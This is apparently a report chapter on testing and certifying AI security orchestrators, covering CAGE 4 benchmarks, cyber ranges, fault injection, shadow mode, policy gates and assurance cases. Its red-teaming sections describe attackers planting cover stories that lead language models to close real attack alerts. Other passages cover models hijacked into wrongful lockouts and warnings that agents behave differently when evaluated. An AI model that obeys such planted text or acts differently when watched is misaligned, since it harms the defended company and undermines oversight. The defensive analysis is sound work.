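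Rice and colleagues had this problem themselves. They had written a program that supervises a trained defender and intervenes with its own commands, and for a month it sent them without checking whether the defender was busy. In a test with an especially destructive attacker, only 60.5% of its commands took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL, the other leading defender whose code is public. The program closed 54% of the gap between KEEP and an ideal defender but only 17% of the gap for H-MARL, so H-MARL seemed much harder to supervise. When the program waited until the defender was idle, these figures were 74% and 73%, so lost commands had caused almost all of the apparent difference.

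Small differences in CAGE 4 scores can also be due to chance. The standard test fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's own random choices. Two runs of an identical defender over the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the leaderboard. Rice and colleagues also checked five published tables that compare defenders or attackers, and none gave all the details needed to compare its numbers. Test procedures for security agents in general are often incomparable, according to Nie and colleagues.

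Newer work with language models looks more promising, but most of it uses other simulators or other roles. *Ask the Expert* (2026) has a language model guide the training of a conventional defender on the first two CAGE challenges. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah gave models full control in a simulator called Cyberwheel. The model first chooses which part of the network to defend, then decides whether to set up a decoy, isolate a computer or do nothing. Without any training for the task, Llama-3.3-70B limited the attacker's successful moves between computers to about 1% of steps on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 computers. They had to retrain the conventional defender for each network size. Smaller models performed less well on larger networks, and letting a model choose only where to defend helped little.

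That is a good result for a model that is no longer new. But the attacker follows a fixed sequence towards one goal, and a real orchestrator has dozens of commands instead of three. Success may also depend on the simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) studied this with attacking agents in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*. One agent won 99.1% of its games in Cyberwheel but only 47.4% in a similar simulator, even though the researchers had translated the observations and commands. A defender's score could drop just as much.

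### Cyber ranges

A cyber range replaces the simulated computers with virtual machines that run real operating systems and security tools. Commands can then fail, arrive late or have side effects that nobody programmed.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used a range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It had 37 machines with simulated staff working on them, while the comparable tests the researchers found all had fewer than ten. An automated attacker worked its way through the network for two hours. The defender could switch a machine off or disconnect it from other parts of the network, and its score combined the damage from the attack with the loss of service.

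A defender with hand-written rules stopped the attacker, but it acted on every alert and so shut down many healthy machines. The best defender trained by reinforcement learning also stopped the attack, with less harm overall. Five people with experience of reading logs did better still, and they handled false alarms better than any of the automated defenders. Five is a small group, but most tests of autonomous defence include no human results, so they don't show whether an analyst would have made the same mistakes.

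Cyber ranges often leave out quiet periods, when no attack is under way. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a language model contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, and in those it blocked the traffic 26 to 76 seconds after its first prompt. Every trial contained an attack, so the results include no false-alarm rate. The 18 trials exclude those in which the model provider returned no usable answer. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing models, but a certification test should count them as failures, because a missing answer in a SOC can mean a missed attack.

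Even a range with quiet periods can't show how often an orchestrator will fail in a particular company, because its simulated employees do only what testers script. If the testers don't think to include a trip to a conference, they won't find out how the orchestrator responds to one.

Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, set up the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme to develop AI defenders for military platforms and networks. Frazer-Nash Consultancy supplies the defenders, while QinetiQ runs the experiments with them and provides the methods and tools for measuring their performance. This division makes it harder for a developer to choose a flattering test. But QinetiQ provides the environments for both training and evaluation, so a defender could still learn to do well in those environments without becoming good at defence in general. QinetiQ's public description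 gives no scores.

In 2023, the research centres CSET and CETaS published a roadmap for autonomous cyber defence that described a path "from lab to ops". Defenders trained by reinforcement learning have made little progress along that path, and in 2026 Rice and colleagues knew of none in production. Meanwhile, commercial products that automatically contain attacks have reached customers' live accounts by a different route.

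### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers damage the orchestrator's inputs on purpose and observe what it does. A small program between the orchestrator and its tools can delay, delete or alter the messages, so nobody has to break the tools themselves. A cyber range is the best place for this because the orchestrator's response then has consequences. A suite for the 03:00 login needs at least these five faults:

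| Fault | What the testers do | What the orchestrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is silent | The EDR never answers the query about the laptop | Retry a fixed number of times, record the laptop's state as unknown, and pass the case to an analyst with a note of what is missing |
| Stale data | The identity system returns sign-ins only up to 18:00, leaving out a login from the airport at 22:00 | Notice that nine hours are missing, ask again, and draw no conclusion about where the employee was in that time |
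| Contradiction | The EDR reports that the laptop contacted the domain, but the firewall has no record of it | Look for an explanation that fits both, consult another source, and report the conflict if it remains |
| Success without action | The identity system confirms that it disabled the account but leaves the thief's session open | Check the list of open sessions, repeat the command once, then call an analyst and keep the incident open |
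| Changed interface | After an update, the EDR gives times in local time instead of UTC | Stop acting on the EDR's data until someone has tested the new version |

When a tool reports nothing, the orchestrator may mistake this for evidence that there is no problem, as GPT-4.1 often did after empty searches in tests by Tsegai and colleagues. Testers should therefore include cases where the tool doesn't respond and cases where it returns an empty result.

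The EDR and the firewall may both be right even when they contradict each other. If the laptop is on a network outside the company, its traffic does not pass through the company's firewall. An orchestrator that relies on the firewall will then dismiss real evidence. One that relies on the EDR may order the firewall to block the domain, which disrupts colleagues on the company network without protecting the laptop.

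The discarded commands in CAGE 4 show why an orchestrator has to verify success independently. After sending a defender a command, Rice and colleagues' supervising program waited at least 32 steps before sending that defender another. It waited even when the simulator had discarded the command, which left the attacker undisturbed for those steps.

A changed interface is the hardest fault to handle. A fixed check on message formats will catch a renamed field but not a time that is two hours off, because the format is still correct. The software around the model can detect this error with a daily test whose answer is known. For instance, a harmless program could start on a spare laptop every day at noon UTC. If the EDR reported that it started at 14:00, something would have changed. Commands can also change meaning. When Castro and colleagues did not define the command "remove", the model treated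 it as disconnecting a computer, but it actually deletes malicious processes.

An orchestrator could pass this suite by handing every case to an analyst. Testers therefore also need cases without faults, which the orchestrator should handle alone. They should test each fault both when a thief is logging in and when the login comes from the real user while travelling. Five faults, three tools and these two explanations for the login make 30 combinations. Running each combination 20 times makes 600 runs, which take 20 hours at two minutes per run.

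For each step, testers should record what the orchestrator ordered, what the tool did and what was actually true. Rice and colleagues had to build such a record themselves because the standard one in CAGE 4 lists only the actions that ran and so omits discarded commands.

Passing all 20 runs of one combination would only rule out a failure rate above 14% at 95% confidence. Fault injection is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often faults occur in use, and it covers only faults that testers have imagined. To catch their fault this way, CrowdStrike's testers would have had to think of a detection file that used one more input value than the sensor supplied.

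### Testers who play the attacker

Testing how well the orchestrator resists deliberate deception requires testers who adapt their attempts to its responses. They work in a test range that uses the same model and standing instructions as the live system, send the orchestrator e-mails and web requests, and log every attempt. The result is the number of attempts and working hours they needed to hide an attack or provoke a lockout.

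Repeated attempts can make a large difference. Canale automated the tester's role with a language model that wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, received only the verdict, and tried again. The first attempt got flash-lite to close 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have left open, and up to eight attempts raised this to 56%. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% after one attempt and did not rise with up to four. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the engineering team had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. Fixed texts that told the model to classify an alert as harmless hardly ever worked.

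An automated tester can run every night. Human testers are slower, but they can combine tactics, such as planting a text and phoning the help desk while posing as a locked-out employee. Neither method can show how likely a real attack is to succeed, or that no better trick exists.

A simple imitation of a model, which testers might attack first to save money, can be a poor guide to the real model. The simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built predicted attack success poorly, and not only for open orders to ignore instructions. Across the three tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.22 and 0.47, and the predictions were off by 22 to 30 percentage points on average.

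### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the orchestrator reads live alerts and queries the live tools, but a program records its containment commands instead of carrying them out. Analysts handle every case as before. This tests the orchestrator on the company's own operational profile, including its travelling staff, incomplete logs and unusual software. The company can measure how many of the recorded commands had the wrong target, how quickly the orchestrator issued them, and how many cases it would have passed to a person.

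The company has to hide the analysts' verdicts from the orchestrator, as well as the orchestrator's verdict from the analysts. Otherwise, if an analyst phones the employee at 03:10 and writes "travelling" in the case file, an orchestrator that opens the file at 03:12 gets credit for the analyst's work.

Shadow mode has the same central weakness as replay. Events respond to the analysts' decisions, not the orchestrator's, so several of the failures described earlier can't occur. The traveller's phone doesn't generate 72 failed logins, because nobody has disabled her account. The hourly staff update has no orchestrator lockout to undo. Nobody learns whether the identity system would have accepted the command. A hundred clean days in shadow mode provide evidence about the orchestrator's first command in each incident, but little about what it would do next.

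The company can estimate some of the missing consequences from its records. For every recorded command to disable an account, it could look up which automatic jobs run under that account and how long an analyst took to clear its owner. A wrongful lockout that an analyst would have reversed in 20 minutes at night is much less serious than one that would have lasted a working day. But this estimate only covers dependencies that the company has on record.

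### Live trials on a few machines

In a live trial, the orchestrator's commands take effect, but only on a small group of machines and for one kind of action. For example, the company might let the orchestrator isolate any of 50 laptops in the IT department while an analyst watches and can reconnect them. Testers can run harmless simulated attacks on some of these laptops. If the company randomly assigns each case to the orchestrator or an analyst, it can compare how long containment took, how much work people lost and how often somebody had to reverse the action.

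This is the first test where an employee whose machine has been isolated might borrow a colleague's laptop and trigger another alert, or where another program might reconnect a machine that the orchestrator has just cut off. It also tests whether the help desk can reverse a mistake as quickly as the company assumes.

A live trial on 50 laptops will not produce a reliable error rate. If a company has 5,000 laptops and 16 containment actions a day, spread evenly, those 50 will see about one action every six days. At that rate, collecting the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 would take 51 years. Staging ten cases every working day would shorten that to 300 working days, but the testers would choose the cases, so the mix would no longer match what the company sees in use.

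A small trial also can't reveal problems of scale. A help desk can easily reconnect 50 laptops but might need days for 5,000. If the trial group is IT staff, they are likely to recognise and work around a mistake that would leave other employees stuck. Some actions, such as blocking a domain on a firewall that serves the whole company, can't be tried on a small group.

### The gap between test and use

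Canale tested the detection methods from his simulation on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days and more than a billion events. The records include a known exercise in which testers attacked the network. In the simulation, the best methods found most attacks with about ten false alarms a day. On the real logs, even with 100 false alarms allowed, only one alert caught any of the testers' activity, and it covered 19 of 169 recorded cases. The software could not distinguish the rest from the many legitimate cases of somebody using a machine for the first time.

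The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the methods work by combining several kinds of log and the laboratory's data contained only one. They also run before the language model, so the result doesn't measure how well the model performs. But an orchestrator can only investigate what the earlier stages pass on, and many companies have incomplete logs too.

Results also got worse on new cases within the simulation. Canale's complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types he had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types he had set aside. Gemini 4 caused no attacks to disappear from the analysts' queue in the three simulated periods used for the main evaluation, but it caused four to disappear in three new periods. A vendor who stopped after the first evaluation could have reported that no attacks were lost. Testers should therefore withhold some attack types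 from whoever writes the rules and instructions, and use them only for the final test.

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. With this gap in mind, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code for security flaws, in weekly sessions over a month. They reported 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding, excluding the wages of the people who checked them. One team used six AI stages that challenged each other's conclusions, and still had a person check every line.

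The trial had encouraging results for finding flaws, but it didn't test response to attacks. A reviewer loses some time on an incorrect finding, but an incorrect isolation stops somebody's work before any reviewer has seen it. The organisers also found that the models produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them. A company that runs an orchestrator in shadow mode may face the same bottleneck, because someone has to determine whether each intended command was right.

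Buyers of commercial products have few independent results to rely on. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a vendor overview, states that no benchmark yet compares the AI products on sale for security operations. It also cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, in which 57% of the teams using AI in their security operations center (SOC) still had a person review every verdict, and only 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically.

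A buyer can compare products in shadow mode without waiting for a laboratory. Commands in shadow mode change nothing, so two or three products can run on the same live alerts at once without interfering with each other. The same people can judge all the intended actions without knowing which product proposed them. In a live trial, the first product to isolate a laptop would change the evidence for the others.

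## Limits on what the orchestrator may do

A vendor would need to test about 35 million commands without a failure to show that its orchestrators lock out every administrator at some customer less than once a year. A program that refuses any order to disable the last two administrator accounts, called a policy gate, prevents that lockout however poor the model's judgement is. If the gate's rules limit the harm whatever the model decides, a certificate could rest mostly on those rules, and engineers could verify a small program instead of a language model.

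*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI systems that test networks for weaknesses, makes the strongest version of this argument. It says that if a gate outside the model checks every command, the probability that a forbidden command runs is zero, even if an attacker controls the model, while a rule in the standing instructions only makes the command less likely to run. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) adds that with a gate, assessors don't have to estimate how likely the model is to obey an attacker, which changes with every new attack. They can instead check whether the rules are right and whether the code enforces them.

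The zero holds only if every command passes through the gate, the code is correct, and the rules don't rely on anything an attacker can write.

A gate that allows or blocks the orchestrator's commands can be small enough to test completely. Suppose 15 of the commands change something. For each one, the gate checks whether the target is ordinary, protected or unknown, how many actions the orchestrator has taken in the past hour (zero to the limit of five), and whether it has already acted on this target today. A computer can test all 15 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 540 combinations in seconds. However, none of these inputs shows whether an account is being used by a thief or by its owner while travelling, so the orchestrator can still make mistakes that the gate allows. The gate limits the damage from those mistakes, but the company still needs trials to estimate how often they happen.

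### What each limit prevents

If an orchestrator holds one administrator's password for all its tools, it can do everything that administrator can. A separate credential for each tool can limit it to disabling and re-enabling ordinary accounts in the identity system, and to isolating and reconnecting laptops through the EDR. The tools enforce these limits themselves, so the limits still hold if the gate has a bug. A restricted role like this stopped Nakajima's agent from running the attacker's programs.

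Credentials can also expire. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes permissions that end after a set time or number of uses, so that an attacker who hijacks a session can't keep using old permissions. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) design a system for financial firms in which each request carries a record of its permitted tools and expiry time. The software refuses any request without this record. The model also reads a file describing the organisation, but nothing in that file can grant a permission. Fatouros and colleagues have not validated the design in production.

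A list of protected machines and accounts stops the orchestrator from acting on targets where even one mistake is unacceptable, such as the payment server, the directory servers, the administrators' accounts and the EDR's own console. Such lists go out of date as the company buys new servers, so it's safer to list what the orchestrator may act on and treat everything else as protected until somebody classifies it. Protected machines still need defending, so alerts about them have to go to a person.

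Caps on actions per hour limit how many times an error can repeat. The model in the BlueSTAR test repeated one mistaken isolation order 313 times. If it had named 313 different laptops instead, a cap of five would have stopped it after the fifth.

Automatic expiry deals with wrongful actions that nobody reports. If a lockout ends by itself after two hours, the traveller regains access to her account even if the help desk never answers. But a thief would regain access too, so the gate should alert an analyst, who can extend the lockout, well before the two hours are up.

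Expiry and manual repair both depend on being able to reverse a command, which McAfee's customers couldn't count on without a network connection. A company could test this every month by having whoever is on duty at night isolate and reconnect a spare laptop without the orchestrator's help. The orchestrator should not be able to run an irreversible command, such as deleting an account, when a reversible one, such as disabling the account, would do.

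The last resort is a stop command, which must not depend on the orchestrator. Someone withdraws the orchestrator's credentials at each tool and cancels the orders still waiting there. That person needs a protected account, and the orchestrator must not be able to block their access to the tools. An instruction typed into the orchestrator's chat window is not enough, because an attacker may control the model that reads it.

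A program can also stop the orchestrator. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, includes a "circuit breaker" that hands the incident to a person when repairs repeatedly fail, when the agent repeatedly attempts actions the rules forbid, or when a change fails to improve the signal that prompted it. The last trigger is of little use for isolation, because an isolated laptop always stops sending signals.

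### The worst case with a cap

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and an attacker gains complete control of the model at 09:00. The orchestrator can send one command a second. In every row of the table except the last, nobody intervenes before 17:00.

| Limits in force | Most accounts disabled at once | Working hours lost by 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | about 36,500 |
| Five accounts an hour | 40 | 180 |
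| Five an hour, each for two hours | 10 | 75 |
| The same, and staff stop the orchestrator and restore all accounts at 10:30 | 10 | 10 |

Without limits on the orchestrator, the attacker locks everyone out within an hour and a half. The cap and automatic expiry together keep the number of people locked out at any one time to ten or fewer.

Ten disabled accounts may still be too many if the attacker can choose them. An extortionist who wants to stop the salaries could lock out five payroll clerks at 09:00 and five more at 10:00, then disable each account again as soon as it comes back. The ten clerks would be out all day without the orchestrator breaking a rule. The company could protect the payroll accounts, or require an analyst's approval before the orchestrator disables the same account twice in a day. Under the second rule, no clerk would lose more than two hours without an analyst's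 approval.

A cap on the number of commands counts a company-wide domain block the same as one account lockout. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead assigns each resource a share of a damage budget and deducts it before the action runs. For example, if the budget were five points an hour, locking an ordinary account might use one point, locking a team's shared account three, and blocking a domain company-wide fifty, so the orchestrator could never block a domain company-wide on its own.

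### Runtime assurance in aviation

Control engineers have long separated untrusted controllers from the parts that keep the system safe. Their best-known design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. It pairs a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee with a simple, safe one, and a monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed for testing complex new controllers safely and updating control systems while they were running.

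If a neural network flies a delivery drone and the simple controller needs 60 metres of height to pull out of the drone's steepest dive, the monitor must switch over while at least 60 metres remain, plus a margin for delays. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety, so it need not complete the delivery. But its abilities determine how much freedom the neural network can have. The untrusted controller may only operate where the safe one can certifiably recover, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main restriction of Simplex.

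Aviation has a standard for this approach, which is known as runtime assurance. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. A manufacturer can use software that traditional methods can't certify if assured components keep its behaviour within bounds. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues of how the standard's second edition took shape, lists four components: one that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function that keeps the aircraft safe. All four need the level of assurance required for the job of the function they restrain. A gate that guards dangerous commands would therefore need testing as strict as those commands warrant.

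Nagarajan and colleagues also explain that wherever the untrusted function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer has to build it or forbid operation there.

ASTM notes that a manufacturer can upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. The same benefit would matter a great deal to a SOC, because the evidence about a policy gate would still hold after a change of language model, although the count of clean trials would start again.

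### A safe fallback for a security team

The standard's examples include a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it can't reach a populated area. A SOC has no equivalent safe fallback. If a monitor removes the orchestrator's authority at 03:00 and nothing else happens, the traveller can keep working, but so can a thief. If the fallback isolates everything suspicious, it causes the disruption an attacker would want.

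The monitor is also weaker than runtime monitors in engineering, which usually compare measurable quantities, such as height, with a formal limit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns agents that change cloud infrastructure, notes that a gate can enforce the procedure for approving a change, but judging what the change means remains probabilistic. A monitor can count that the orchestrator has disabled six accounts in an hour, but it can't detect that one of them belonged to an innocent user who was travelling.

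The company therefore has to choose a fallback for each kind of case. For the 03:00 login, ending the session and demanding a new second factor delays a travelling employee by a minute and stops a thief who has only the password, but not one who can trick the employee into approving again. An old playbook can also serve as the simple controller, since reviewers can check every branch and it need not catch everything the model would. For the payment server, the fallback might be to leave it running and phone an analyst. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, but unlike a pilot already in the cockpit, the analyst may be asleep when the call comes.

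The natural fallback for closing alerts is to have a person read them. Under aviation's coverage rule, the orchestrator should close an alert without human review only if something independent would reveal a wrong closure. That could be a second alert about the same attack, a rule that sends serious alerts to analysts whatever the orchestrator decides, or regular checks on a sample of closed cases.

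### Canale's gated pipeline

Canale tested a gate of this kind in his simulated company, where ungated models had erased between 31% and 44% of the attacks they were shown. The detection stage gives each alert a risk score from 0 to 1. Rare, severe signals and alerts scoring at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, bypassing the model. Gemini 4 reads the rest and may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90%.

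Over three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks, the results were:

| Stage | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Detected before the model | 127 (61%) |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model decided | 102 |
| Left to the model's decision | 25 |
| Lost through the model's decision | 0 |

The system kept all 61%, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The most useful figure for a certificate is that 102 of the 209 attacks (49%) would still have reached analysts if the model had closed everything it was allowed to close. That floor doesn't depend on the quality of the model, which mattered when a small model that Canale had trained himself lost 15 of the 25 attacks left to it. It output 90% confidence with every answer, so the confidence requirement did nothing, and only the rules based on risk and severity kept the other attacks from being closed.

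Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable. Even if the cases were independent, the result would only rule out a loss rate above 11% at 95% confidence. The model also closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, though each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. On three new simulated periods, the system kept 57% of the attacks and the model lost four.

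The gate also accounts for only part of the result. Removing the confidence requirement would have lost four more attacks in the original periods and avoided 2.5 false alarms a day. Better detection before the model made a much larger difference. In one period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with a simpler detection stage and 67% with the better one, with the same number of false alarms.

Deliberate deception also had less effect under the gate's limits. In a separate test of the basic alert sorter, an attacker who could retry got flash-lite to close 56% of the targeted attacks without the limits and 30% with them. For Gemini 4, the figure fell from 17% to 8%. Against the complete pipeline, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but the attacker couldn't reach the other alerts those attacks had raised.

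A gate has no effect on an attack that never becomes an alert, and the pipeline detected only 17% of the attacks whose types Canale had excluded from tuning. The evaluation shows that fixed rules can limit the harm from wrongly closed alerts, but it doesn't measure wrongful actions because the pipeline issued no containment commands.

### Human approval

The obvious way to limit dangerous commands is to require a person to approve them. According to TechInformed, the six agencies that issued the May guidance on agents want human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or have a large effect, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

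Approval takes time. At ten minutes each, the 76 daily reviews in Canale's simulation would occupy an analyst for nearly 13 hours, and the median time to containment was almost half an hour. For actions that are easy to reverse, a company can let the orchestrator act at once and have the action lapse unless a person confirms it within two hours.

The person must also be able to catch mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have both followed wrong advice and overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. According to the report, the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

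An accurate orchestrator may make the problem worse. If it proposes 16 actions a day and one in 500 is wrong, the analysts see about one wrong proposal a month. An analyst who approves every proposal unread will be right 99.8% of the time and get almost no practice at spotting errors.

There is little direct evidence from SOCs about over-reliance on AI. The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues ranked it above invented facts among their concerns, but the researchers still call for an experiment comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on fieldwork in which two researchers joined a SOC as analysts, argues instead that an analyst is unlikely to accept an AI system's output without checking it. Both could be right if analysts start out sceptical but check less after months of correct proposals.

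The design of the request affects how much people over-rely on the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than working it out alone. A fluent paragraph about why the laptop must be infected could therefore make over-reliance worse, while a link to the EDR record that settles the question would probably reduce it. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it saves them less time.

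An approval should cover only one command, as it does in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. The reviewer there sees who made the request and why, the exact command, and a preview of its effect. The approval also expires. With a five-minute limit, the delayed order that locked out the traveller at 03:21 would have lapsed long before it took effect.

Attackers can also exploit the approval step by provoking 200 requests at 03:00 and hoping that a tired analyst approves them in bulk. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed limit on the number of requests. Requests over the limit must be sent elsewhere, for instance to a second analyst, because an attacker could otherwise use up the quota to keep a genuine case from being seen.

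A company can measure how many errors analyst approval catches by mixing staged mistakes into real requests. If analysts reject 12 of 20 staged lockouts of innocent employees, approval removes about 60% of such errors, and an error rate of one in 500 would fall to one in 1,250. This assumes that real errors are no harder to spot than staged ones.

### Wrong rules, harmful combinations and lost speed

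Fixed rules can be wrong, and a wrong rule gives false confidence. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research agent for SOCs, can't finalize a verdict without evidence from at least two distinct sources. That rule is sensible, but the SIEM and the identity system could satisfy it even when both use the same faulty list of locations. Some rules also depend on information that comes from the attacker. The orchestrator gets the domain to block from the logs, where an attacker could plant the address of the company's bank.

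A wrong rule fails the same way every time, so engineers can find it, correct it and test all 540 combinations again. They can also add a check that uses only the company's own data, such as refusing to block any domain that more than 50 employees visited last week. That would protect the bank's address but not a small supplier's. The company will still discover some missing rules only after an accident, which is a reason to keep several independent limits.

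Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the same problem in telephone networks, where one controller increases capacity while another saves energy. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they can degrade the service. In a SOC, the three commands that locked out the administrators at night would not exceed any cap.

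The best remedy is to write some rules about the state a command would produce instead of the command itself. Before each action, the gate can check that at least two administrators could still sign in and reach the security tools afterward. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested limits for the same reason, with each outer level restricting everything within it. Neither measure covers programs outside the gate, such as a second orchestrator run by an outside SOC. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and reacting when those assumptions stop being true, but list experimental evaluation among the open challenges.

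Finally, tight limits can remove the benefit of automation, leaving a company no better off than it was with its playbooks. Suppose malware infects 40 laptops within minutes. With a cap of five isolations an hour, the orchestrator would isolate the last group seven hours after the first, and the malware would have spread further by then.

Caps can differ by action. Isolating an ordinary laptop by mistake does far less harm than letting an infection spread, so the cap on isolating laptops might be 50 an hour while the cap on disabling accounts stays at five. When the orchestrator reaches a cap, the gate can page an analyst, who raises the cap for the next hour. The company can choose a cap by counting how often its past incidents would have reached it.

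It's also unclear how much the limits reduce the orchestrator's benefits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews language-model agents that run networks and IT systems. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act in a continuous loop. It recommends giving each level of authority its own permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and means of reversal. A company can then loosen one limit at a time, starting with an action it has already practised reversing.

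## The case for granting authority over one action

Before a company loosens one of these limits, somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough and write down why. Engineers call this written argument an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) uses the definition in the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, under which an assurance case contains a top claim, the argument for it, and the underlying evidence and assumptions, in a form that an auditor can check.

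The top claim, that an orchestrator is acceptable, can't be tested directly, so the argument usually splits it into sub-claims that can, such as that an isolated laptop comes back online within an hour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the bridge between the evidence and the claim. Without it, a customer has to guess what a folder of test reports proves.

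A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, and it often starts with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small drone's safety case includes the claim that the battery charge is sufficient for the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The paper sorts published defeaters into seven categories, from faulty logic to outdated evidence. The sample was only six safety arguments from ten papers, so the categories work better as a checklist than as a complete list. People who write a case tend to look for evidence that confirms it, so someone else should search for the defeaters.

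### One action and one class of targets

A vendor would probably prefer a single approval for the whole product. Suppose its evidence is 2,995 containment actions without a failure, and one in 500 of them was against an administrator's account. Only about six actions involved administrators, and six clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 39% on those accounts. Approving the whole product on this evidence would be what Gohar and colleagues call a hasty generalisation. In their example, somebody concludes from two one-minute flights that a battery will last eight minutes.

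Actions also differ in how much harm a mistake can do, how quickly someone can reverse them and how often the company can test them. A case should therefore name one action and one class of targets, in terms that a program can enforce. For example, it could list the serial numbers of 4,600 devices, because "low-risk devices" is too vague for a policy gate to enforce.

### A worked case: one laptop for one hour

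In this illustration with invented figures, a company has 5,000 employees and its orchestrator would isolate about four laptops a day. The top claim is that for the next six months, the orchestrator may isolate any of 4,600 listed employee laptops without prior approval if the EDR has recorded a suspicious program on it. Each isolation will last at most 60 minutes, and at most one in 50 will be wrongful. The orchestrator may not close alerts, so analysts still see everything they saw before.

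An hour of lost work costs $50. An attacker who keeps using the laptop while an analyst decides does $5,000 of damage on average. By the threshold formula, isolating the laptop pays off once the probability of an attack exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. By cost alone, the company could accept 99 wrongful isolations for every correct one, but frequent isolations would lead people to use personal machines, so the security manager limits wrongful isolations to 1 in 50. At four isolations a day, that allows about 29 wrongful ones a year. Another company could reasonably choose 1 in 20.

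| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 isolation in 50 is wrongful | 313 incidents with at most two wrongful orders, according to people who phoned the employee or examined the laptop | The next six months resemble the test period |
| The laptop is back online within 60 minutes | 299 timed isolations of spare laptops without an overrun | The timer runs on the laptop itself, so it works even if the orchestrator fails |
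| The orchestrator can't isolate anything off the list, or more than 50 laptops an hour | A complete test of the gate's rules, and failed attempts to isolate a server with the orchestrator's credentials | Every command passes through the gate |
| An analyst takes over before the hour is up | 59 unannounced drills, mostly at night, all answered in time | Staffing stays the same |
| Acting at once prevents damage that waiting would allow | Data on intruders' speed and the company's own approval times | The attacker needs this laptop |

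At 95% confidence, the 299 isolations support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and the 59 drills support one below 1 in 20. For the first sub-claim, 149 incidents without a failure would also have been enough, but that plan would reject too many good products. An orchestrator with a failure rate of 1 in 200 has a 47% chance of handling 149 incidents without a failure, compared with a 79% chance of failing at most twice in 313.

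The strongest defeater is deliberate deception. The rate of 1 in 50 covers only accidents, and an attacker may be able to provoke isolations by getting employees to open a harmless file that resembles malware. The defense against this relies on the gate rather than the model. If the gate also requires approval before the orchestrator isolates the same laptop twice in a day, even an attacker who completely controls the model can take only an hour from each of 400 people in an eight-hour day. That would cost $20,000, which the company decides it can afford.

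Besides the fact that isolations change the evidence, results from shadow mode may not carry over to live use because language-model agents may behave differently while being evaluated, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. The company therefore collects the 313 incidents using live isolations, with an analyst approving each one, and keeps counting after it drops the approval step. The agent's behaviour could still change when approval ends, but the continued count would reveal this within weeks.

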